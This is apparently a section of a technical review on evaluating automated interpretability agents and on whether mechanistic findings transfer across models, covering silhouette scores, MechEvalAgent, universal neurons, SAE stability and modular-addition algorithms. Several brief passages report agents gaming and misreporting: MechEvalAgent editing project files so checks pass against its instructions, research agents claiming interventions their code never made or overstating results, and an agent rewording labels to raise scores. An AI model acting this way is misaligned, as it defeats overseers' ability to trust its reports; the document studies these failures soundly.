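Haklay and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs no human answer, which is to test whether heads that the agent puts in the same group are interchangeable. An attention head's query and key weights (KQ) determine where it attends, and its output and value weights (OV) determine what it writes to the residual stream. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions.

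The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the model's original distribution over next tokens, $Q$ is its distribution after the swap, and $M$ is the average of the two,

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The divergence is 0 when the swap changes nothing. Haklay and colleagues swapped the KQ weights and the OV weights separately, on 40 example prompts, and defined the distance between two heads as

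$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

These distances give each head a *silhouette score*. If $a$ is its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group, the score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A name mover whose average distance is 0.1 to the other name movers and 0.4 to the nearest other group would score 0.75. A negative score means a head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for random groups, the published groups, and the groups the two automated systems formed.

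| Task | Random | Published | Agent, average run | Agent, best run | One-shot, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

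The published groups beat random ones on every task, which is evidence that human researchers found real structure. The agent's groups also beat random ones, but they were less coherent on average than the published groups, most clearly in entity tracking. The agent's best runs beat the published groups on three tasks, though the best of many runs overstates how well any system usually does. Results varied a lot between runs, and Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose among them when there is no reference answer.

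That would work only if the score tracked correctness. On four of the five tasks, runs with higher scores tended to agree better with the published groups. The rank correlation was 0.74 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the circuit Claude had memorised, and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three others. On the fifth, the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M, it was 0.03.

Swapping also tests only how the heads are grouped, so an agent that sorted them correctly but described every group wrongly would get a perfect score. Two heads can look interchangeable because neither affects the output much, or because backup heads compensate for the change. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

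### Humans and agents on the same test

Researchers can grade people and agents by the same test instead of treating the human answer as correct. Parkhamchuk and Payne did this for 27 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. Interpretability researchers wrote explanations after testing prompts and amplifying the features. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 did much the same with its own tools, and a standard one-shot program wrote explanations from examples alone. The interpretability researchers averaged 67.6% over three automatic scores, including detection and fuzzing, while the agent averaged 81.6% and the one-shot program 83.8%.

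Parkhamchuk and Payne blame the scoring more than the researchers. One feature is active on "so" in "so far", "thus" in "thus far" and "to" in "to date". The researchers' explanation covered all three phrases and scored 59% on detection, while the label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The researchers had looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, and the qualifications they added to their explanation seem to have made the scorer less accurate. This is plausible, but the sample is small, and the human explanations were judged better by criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne chose and that the researchers were trying to meet.

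The scores also shaped the agent's behaviour. In one run it reworded an explanation 45 times for a gain of 2%, without investigating the feature further. It rarely amplified features to see their effect on the output, because describing that effect did not raise the scores.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) used newer agents and a harder task. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax forms, and must find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. It can write its own test texts and see which features they activate. The benchmark then tests the agent's choice and an expert's choice in the same way, so an agent can pick a different feature without penalty and can do better than the expert.

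The best agents came close to the experts at finding a feature that is active on the concept and inactive on similar texts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, Kimi K3 scored 92.9 and the experts scored 98.9. The agents did much worse on *steering*, which measures how much amplifying the feature makes the model write about the concept. Grok 4.6 had the highest score of any agent, 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts.

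The steering gap probably exaggerates the difference in skill. The agents could only measure activations, not try steering, before they submitted a feature, while some of the expert features came from a public collection chosen for steering.

### Running the research again

All these comparisons cover only the final answer. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an agent that also examines how researchers reached that answer. It runs on Claude Code and uses an interpretability project's plan, code, data and report to review the project in three parts.

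1. *Coherence.* It checks whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusions.
2. *Reproducibility.* It checks the code for errors. A fresh session of the same model, which cannot see the report, then repeats the experiments from the plan and the code, and another agent compares the new results with the original ones. Numbers have to agree within 5%.
3. *Generalisability.* It looks for at least one example of the finding in a new model and one in new data. If the project proposes a new method, it also tries the method on a similar task.

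Each part is a list of yes-or-no checks. Bai and colleagues ran every review three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run.

They applied this to 30 projects. In ten, a research agent had replicated published work, such as the indirect-object circuit. In another ten, an agent had explored an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories from published human research. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

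Those figures look worse than they are, since a single failure in a single run was enough to count against a project, and the checks covered faults as minor as repeated blocks of code. The human projects passed 79% of individual checks, the replications 75% and the open-ended projects 76%. The most common coherence failure was the lack of any error bars or statistical tests, which affected all 20 agent-run projects and four of the ten human ones.

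Some failures were much more serious. In the indirect-object replication, the research agent reported that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning that it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. The acronym project gave a correlation of 0.66, but its code had used only the first 20 examples, and the full set gave 0.72. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the system, described agents that claimed to have disabled components when their code had not. One agent's "validation" only checked whether each component was on the list of components it had started with, which a reader could not have noticed from the report alone.

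A failed re-run can also be the fault of whoever re-ran the work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had four agents try to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. Even when the original researchers had released their code, data and trained weights, the best agent succeeded on only 41% of papers. With no code to start from, the best rate was 15%. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents mostly gave up early. None of the four ran on a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and stronger ones may do better, as Mechanist's reproductions suggest. A failure is much more informative when the reviewer can point to its cause, such as a missing file or a line of code that drops most of the data.

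### When both reviewers can be wrong

To compare MechEvalAgent with human reviewers, Bai and colleagues had one of three experts review each project with the same checklists. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the agent took from under 30 minutes to about an hour. The experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others.

In at least one case, running the code showed that the human reviewer was mistaken. The reviewer had criticised a project for switching to a different model for no reason, but the code switched only after the first model failed to load. Only the experts found 20 of the problems, and some of these needed more judgement. For example, one report presented a neuron's effect as an average over a whole task, when the number came from one part of the task.

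The count of 51 is doubtful because the same paper elsewhere gives, for each project, the average number of problems that only the agent found, and those averages add up to about 137. The experts rated the agent's reviews above 4.7 out of 5 in every category, but they did so after reading the agent's reasons, and all three were among the paper's authors.

On individual checks, MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed over 80% of the time. Some of this agreement is expected by chance, because most checks pass. Two reviewers who each passed a random 77% of checks would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65% of them. When Bai and colleagues took away the agent's ability to run code, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, whether it could still read the code or saw only the report. This was mostly because it marked too many checks as failed. The experts had run the code themselves,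 so this drop is good evidence that running it matters.

This doesn't show that MechEvalAgent is impartial. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files so that a check would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. It also tended to resolve unclear cases in the project's favour. Human reviewers don't provide a firm standard either. Tan notes that they can disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise, and says the team doesn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

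The overlap between two imperfect reviewers does give a rough idea of what both missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the experts' 87 problems, or 77%. If it found the same share of all problems, and all 118 of its findings were real, the total would be

$$\frac{87 \times 118}{67} \approx 153$$

Together, the experts and the agent found 138 problems, which leaves about 15 that neither noticed. This estimate assumes that the two find problems independently. But both are likely to catch the obvious problems and miss the subtle ones, especially when they use the same checklist, so the number they both missed is probably higher.

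## Transfer studies: does a finding in one model hold in another?

MechEvalAgent's test of generality is lenient, because a finding passes if a single example of it appears in one new model. Other researchers have studied the same question in several networks and measured how often a finding recurs. The rate depends on how closely the networks are related and on what counts as the same finding. For example, two models may have attention heads that do the same job in different layers, or may run the same algorithm on neurons that don't match.

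*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which networks can be alike. Networks may give the same outputs (functional), reach them by the same steps (algorithmic), hold the same information in their activations (representational), or have individual components that do the same specialised job (implementation).

### Networks that differ only in their seed

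Gurnee and colleagues tested for similarity at the implementation level and chose networks that were as alike as possible. They took five GPT-2 medium models, trained on the same data from different random seeds, and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most closely correlated neuron in each of the other four.

Each copy has 98,304 neurons, so some will correlate fairly well by luck. To allow for this, the researchers also looked for the best match among random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. A neuron's *excess correlation* is the amount by which real neurons match it better than mixtures do:

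$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{\,m}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other copies, $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{\,m}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with mixture $j$. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 among neurons and 0.2 among mixtures, its excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. By this measure, just over 1% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia-160M, and about 4% were universal in GPT-2 small.

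Most of the universal neurons had a clear meaning. One is active just after a comma, another in medical text, and a third makes the model less likely to produce a year between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training. They appeared early, over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints, and disabling them made the model's predictions significantly worse.

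Many neurons are polysemantic, so the other 96% to 99% could still represent the same properties in each copy, but in different combinations of neurons, so that no single pair matches. Coarser comparisons show more agreement. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the large-scale structure of a small language model was strikingly similar across four seeds, although the details differed.

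### When only the autoencoder changes

SAE features seem a better unit than neurons for comparing networks because they are meant to separate the properties that neurons mix together, but they vary from run to run even when the subject model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on one model's activations, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the SAE's seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximise overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

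About 33,000 features were learned by each SAE on Pythia-160M, and 42% of them were shared, compared with 30% of the roughly 131,000 features per SAE on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

Features without a partner could still have good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. A high label score therefore doesn't guarantee that training the SAE again would produce the same feature.

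In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of feature recurs across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because these SAEs were smaller. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller SAEs.

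Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were often active on fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the SAE's reconstructions or the model's predictions, while removing stable features did far more, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often.

The unstable features were not just noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another has the features

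$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right),\quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

Each set consists of three perpendicular unit vectors, which together can describe every point in the space. But the largest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 2/3, below the threshold of 0.7, so the two SAEs share no features by the usual test.

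Comparing two models by training a separate SAE on each is risky, because two SAEs trained on the same model can share only 42% of their features. A low overlap between SAEs from different models is therefore weak evidence of how much the models differ.

### Longer training and larger models

Attention heads are easier to compare than SAE features, because researchers can test each head for a particular job. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the indirect-object circuit during training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At every size, name mover heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens, at about the time the model learned the task.

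Individual heads sometimes changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over this function, and the model continued to do the task well. A circuit diagram that names particular heads could therefore become outdated if the model is trained further, even if the algorithm stays the same.

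Tigges and colleagues checked the algorithm by scoring how much each step depended on the expected kind of head. The score is the effect of disabling those heads divided by the effect of disabling every component that could influence the same step. For example, if disabling everything that feeds the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2, and disabling only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.2, the score is 60%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed fairly steady through training and were also high in the larger models.

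The larger models' circuits had duplicate token heads, but the one in Pythia-160M did not. Copy suppression heads, which make the model less likely to repeat an earlier word, suppress the right name in GPT-2 small but the wrong name in Pythia. The same kind of head can therefore have opposite effects on a task in two models.

These results are good evidence that the main steps recur within the Pythia family, but weaker evidence that the whole algorithm does, because the researchers tested for kinds of head they already knew about. With a score of 60%, other mechanisms may also contribute. The tasks were also easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

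Trott calls the five kinds of correspondence described earlier *axes*. The table gives an example of each. Several examples involve *induction heads*, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by promoting "B" after "A B … A".

| Axis | What has to correspond | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job a component does | Models of many sizes have induction heads |
| Developmental | When it forms in training | Several kinds of specialised head form after 2 to 10 billion tokens |
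| Positional | Its layer or relative depth | Heads with a certain job are about halfway through each model |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | Induction heads use the output of previous-token heads |
| Configurational | The geometry of its weights or activations | Networks that do clock arithmetic arrange the numbers in a circle |

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The test used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A head's score was the average share of attention it gave to the previous token across ten short stories.

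In all four sizes, such heads emerged after about 2 billion tokens. Trott plotted the highest score in each model over training and compared the curves. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and positions varied more between sizes than between seeds.

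The correlations slightly overstate how uniform the timing was. The larger models developed these heads earlier, but any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what the model does with their output, so the functional axis remains untested. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) similarly found that Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M developed candidate heads for distinguishing the senses of ambiguous words at similar points in training.

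### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute about whether networks learn the same algorithm concerns modular addition, the task of adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by $n$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this with $n = 59$. The networks usually represented the numbers as points around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/n$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets the order of the numbers around the circle. Earlier researchers had described a *clock* algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the result. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use a different algorithm, which they called *pizza*.

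The pizza algorithm starts by finding the midpoint between the two numbers' points:

$$\cos\left(\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint lies on a line whose direction depends on the sum of the numbers, and its distance from the centre depends on their difference. An MLP layer then doubles the angle, and the network compares the result with each possible answer $c$. The two algorithms give these logits:

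$$\text{clock: } \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right)\right|\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

On a 12-hour dial with $k = 1$, the clock algorithm always gives the right answer a logit of 1. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 7 + 6, but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 1 + 7 it gives every answer a logit of 0, because 1 and 7 are opposite and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with a single circle and 91.4% of the time with three.

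This difference in the logits lets researchers test which algorithm a network uses. In a network whose attention was fixed to weight the two numbers equally, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%. A network with ordinary attention behaved more like the clock algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from one type to the other, networks switched sharply between the algorithms. They concluded that small changes in design can lead to a different algorithm, even with the same training data. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they checked the MLP layer's output for every input to confirm that it doubles the angle, but did not show how it does so.

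McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more general algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron is active for a group of numbers close together on its circle. Different frequencies group the numbers differently, and combining enough of these groups identifies the right answer.

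Under this account, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of $n$. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for clock networks, pizza networks and most of the MLPs they trained. The exception was MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which use every available frequency.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock, as first described, doesn't arise in practice. In Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, they found that the inputs to the first layer of neurons at a given frequency formed the same flat disc in both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza. Averaging two points on a circle produces this shape. But an MLP that received the two numbers side by side kept them separate, and its activations formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

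Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the inputs to the neurons, while Zhong and colleagues looked mainly at the logits. The same neuron inputs can lead to different logits if later steps differ. On Zhong and colleagues' scale, 0 means that the logit of the right answer depends only on the distance between the two numbers, and 1 means that distance is irrelevant. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. The shared disc doesn't by itself explain that gap.

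The disagreement is therefore partly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found a milder case, where two training rules led to the same trigonometric computation but one network spread it over more frequencies. The difference between the clock and pizza algorithms matters for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, but the general algorithm is enough to explain why a handful of frequencies suffices.

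### Belief heads in three model families

The comparisons so far have been within one model family or between toy networks. Mechanist, the agent system that starts from a research topic, studied how language models keep facts apart from other people's beliefs, and looked for the same mechanism in models from different developers. In one prompt, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles, when it was in fact in New Jersey. The model then had to complete a sentence about either where James thinks the final is held or where it is actually held.

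In Pythia-1B, Mechanist identified one attention head, 4.1, that matters for answering questions about what a person believes. Setting its output to zero cut accuracy on those questions from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on questions about reality was still 0.71 and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on reality questions from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on belief questions to 1.00. Disabling random heads changed little.

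Each question compares two possible answers, so guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.34 means the model now usually preferred the true answer even when the question was about James. Without the other three heads, it mostly gave James's answer even when the question was about reality. Two competing sets of heads would explain these results better than a general loss of ability.

Wang, Fang and colleagues report that Mechanist reproduced the belief heads in OLMo, an openly released model family, and also located such heads in Qwen2.5. The table lists them by layer and head number.

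| Model | Head for attributed beliefs | Heads for reality |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | None clearly located | None clearly located |
| Pythia-1B | 4.1 | 9.1, 7.5, 12.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 5.22 | 25 heads |
| OLMo-1B | 2.11 | 9.9, 11.9, 9.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2.7 | 25 heads |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.10 | 20.9, 14.3, 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.9 | 16.10, 20.4, 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.12 | 9 heads |

Seven of the eight models show the same division between heads for attributed beliefs and heads for reality. The head for attributed beliefs is always in one of the first six layers, but its position in one model doesn't predict its exact position in another. The heads for reality vary more, and larger models spread this function across many heads.

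This is weaker evidence than correctly predicting a mechanism in advance, because Mechanist ran a new search in each model and could choose whichever heads mattered there. It also chose and tested the heads on questions from the same dataset, which tends to favour the chosen heads. In a further experiment with new facts, Mechanist amplified the heads that suited each question, and accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. The largest gain was in the one model where the search had not clearly located any belief heads, so a gain doesn't show that the heads were correctly identified.

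### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train several models' features together instead of matching them after training. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one feature dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature, such as feature 500, is meant to stand for the same thing in all four.

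The models divide text into different tokens, so the method first cuts each text into stretches that begin and end at the same place in every model. It then chooses which features are active by adding up the models' votes. If $a_m$ is the list of model $m$'s feature activations, the active features are the $k$ largest entries of

$$\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}$$

Dividing each model's list of activations by its Euclidean length keeps a model with large activations from dominating the choice of features. Suppose one model's activations are (30, 40, 0) and another's are (0, 0.6, 0.8). Without rescaling, they sum to (30, 40.6, 0.8), so the top two features are the first model's top two. After rescaling, the lists are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which sum to (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), so the top two are the second and third features. Half of the training steps select features using only one randomly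 chosen model's activations, so that people can later use the dictionary with a single model.

The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately on each model. One model's features could also reconstruct another model's activations, explaining about 75% of the variance. Labels for the shared features scored about as well as labels for separate SAEs, although this comparison covered only labels that had already passed a clarity test. Researchers can also add a new model without changing the dictionary, so its features already have labels. That could save much of the work of labelling each new model from scratch.

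It's less clear that the four models had these features in common to begin with. Training rewards each model's features for reconstructing the other models' activations, so it produces some of the agreement itself. Some could also come from the input, because all the models process the same words and, as Heap and colleagues found, even random networks have features for particular words. The best evidence for real similarity is that the labels carried over between models, since training did not directly reward features for having the same meaning. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

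### Do large models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become larger and more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from images and others from text. If this is true, findings should transfer better between more capable models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons the evidence had looked stronger than it was. Larger models have more dimensions, and many similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions even when two representations are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, but two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best match will look better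 by luck alone.

To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs. For a vision model that processed photographs and a language model that processed their captions, this means matching each photograph with the wrong caption. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeated the shuffle many times, choosing the best pair of layers again each time, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced.

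After this correction, the growing similarity on global measures, which compare the overall arrangement of the inputs, largely disappeared. Agreement about nearest neighbours remained. To measure it, researchers take the $k$ inputs closest to a given input in each model and count how many are the same. With $n$ inputs, the overlap expected by chance is

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

For 1,001 inputs and ten neighbours, that is 1%, however many dimensions the models have. The models disagreed on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are close to each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

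Even this narrower convergence is weak evidence of shared mechanisms. Both the clock and the pizza networks arrange numbers in circles, yet researchers still dispute whether they use the same algorithm. Several results also suggest that components do not become more alike as models grow. GPT-2 medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, and Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B each used 25 heads where their smaller relatives used three. However, Trott found that previous-token heads developed on more similar schedules in larger models. There is not yet good reason to expect mechanisms to transfer more easily just because the models are larger.

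### Broad descriptions recur more easily

In these studies, a component's function recurs across models more often than its location or the exact neurons or features involved. This may be partly because descriptions of function are easier to satisfy. Many different heads could count as attending to the previous token, while few pairs of features reach a cosine similarity of 0.7. At the extreme, every network that has learned modular addition fits the description "performs modular addition", however it computes the sum.

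A fair comparison therefore needs to measure how often an unrelated component would fit the same description. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons by comparing them with random mixtures, and Mechanist did something similar by disabling random heads. The description should also predict something that wasn't used to write it. The pizza account, for example, predicts that a network using a single circle will fail on numbers opposite each other on that circle.

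For an automated system working on a new model, earlier findings are most useful as guesses about what to look for. An agent that knows about name-mover heads can look for heads that copy names, which may be much quicker than starting with no hypothesis. It still has to find the heads in the new model and test them by intervening on them.

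## Large-scale surveys of neurons and use in safety audits

The models people most want to understand have no known correct interpretations to check results against, and researchers have published analyses of only a few of their circuits. Some groups have still applied automated methods to these models. The interpretability company Goodfire surveyed neurons in large open models and concluded that most have one main function. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into written descriptions, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

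### Superposition and the case against it

Researchers moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because of superposition, the idea that properties outnumber neurons and have to share them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three properties. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0),\quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right),\quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

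The layer's activation $x$ is the sum of the directions of the properties that are present. To detect property $i$, a later layer computes $w_i \cdot x$ and treats negative results as zero. If only the first property is present, the three results are 1, −½ and −½, so the later layer detects only the first property. If the first two are present together, the results are ½, ½ and −1, so it still detects the right properties, but at half strength.

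The arrangement is arbitrary, because swapping any two directions would work equally well. If real networks work like this, two properties sharing a neuron is no evidence that they are related, and researchers have to undo the mixing before they can study the properties.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, which he once accepted. He worked on both *Zoom In* and OpenAI's neuron labels. One famous piece of evidence was a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Another was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons, supposedly for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports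 that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second circuit of this kind.

Both examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to its architecture. In a network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If neurons responded to unrelated things because the network lacked room, this should have been most common in the smallest versions. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is a reasonable argument against superposition in that network, although it relies on Cammarata's own judgement of what is interpretable, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

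He attributes most of the remaining cases to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts responding to new patterns during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

A long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. The training record is a better test of the account than the finished neuron, because the account predicts that "diy" appears before "do it yourself". Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has looked. In an independent test, someone would predict the intermediate stages of randomly chosen neurons before looking at the earlier checkpoints.

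### Counting jobs in Qwen3-32B

In many recent language models, a neuron's activation $a$ is the product of two parts:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input at one token, and $g$ and $u$ are lists of learned weights. If $g \cdot x$ is 2, the activation $a$ is about 5.3 when $u \cdot x$ is 3 and about −5.3 when $u \cdot x$ is −3. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations have opposite direct effects. Each sign is called a *neuron pole*.

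In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Counting poles separately makes sense because they have opposite effects, but it means the 90% is not a share of neurons, since a neuron that is positive for winter sports and negative for botany counts as two poles with one main function each.

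The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages and technologies of the era, such as steam engines. The neuron has one job under a strict cut-off and several related jobs under a looser one. Based on small samples, he estimates that closer to 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are counted. Errors in the audit can also lower the figure. Because the tool looked only at the preceding text, it listed "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron that were often predictions that the next word was "boat". Cammarata advises against relying heavily on the figure, and says he kept it because early readers wanted at least a rough one.

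In 2023, OpenAI's labelling project found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the measure Cammarata calls its most generous.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | One sign of a neuron |
| Requirement | A short label predicts the activations closely | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |
| Weak activations | Affect the score through random excerpts | Count only above a chosen threshold |
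| Share that meets it | 1.7% | About 90% |

The share of neurons that count as well explained depends on the criterion. In OpenAI's 2023 study, over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had labels that scored at least 0.8. The more generous 2026 measure gives a share about five times as high. If a neuron also responds to related things that its label leaves out, its score falls under the 2023 measure, but this doesn't disqualify it under the 2026 one.

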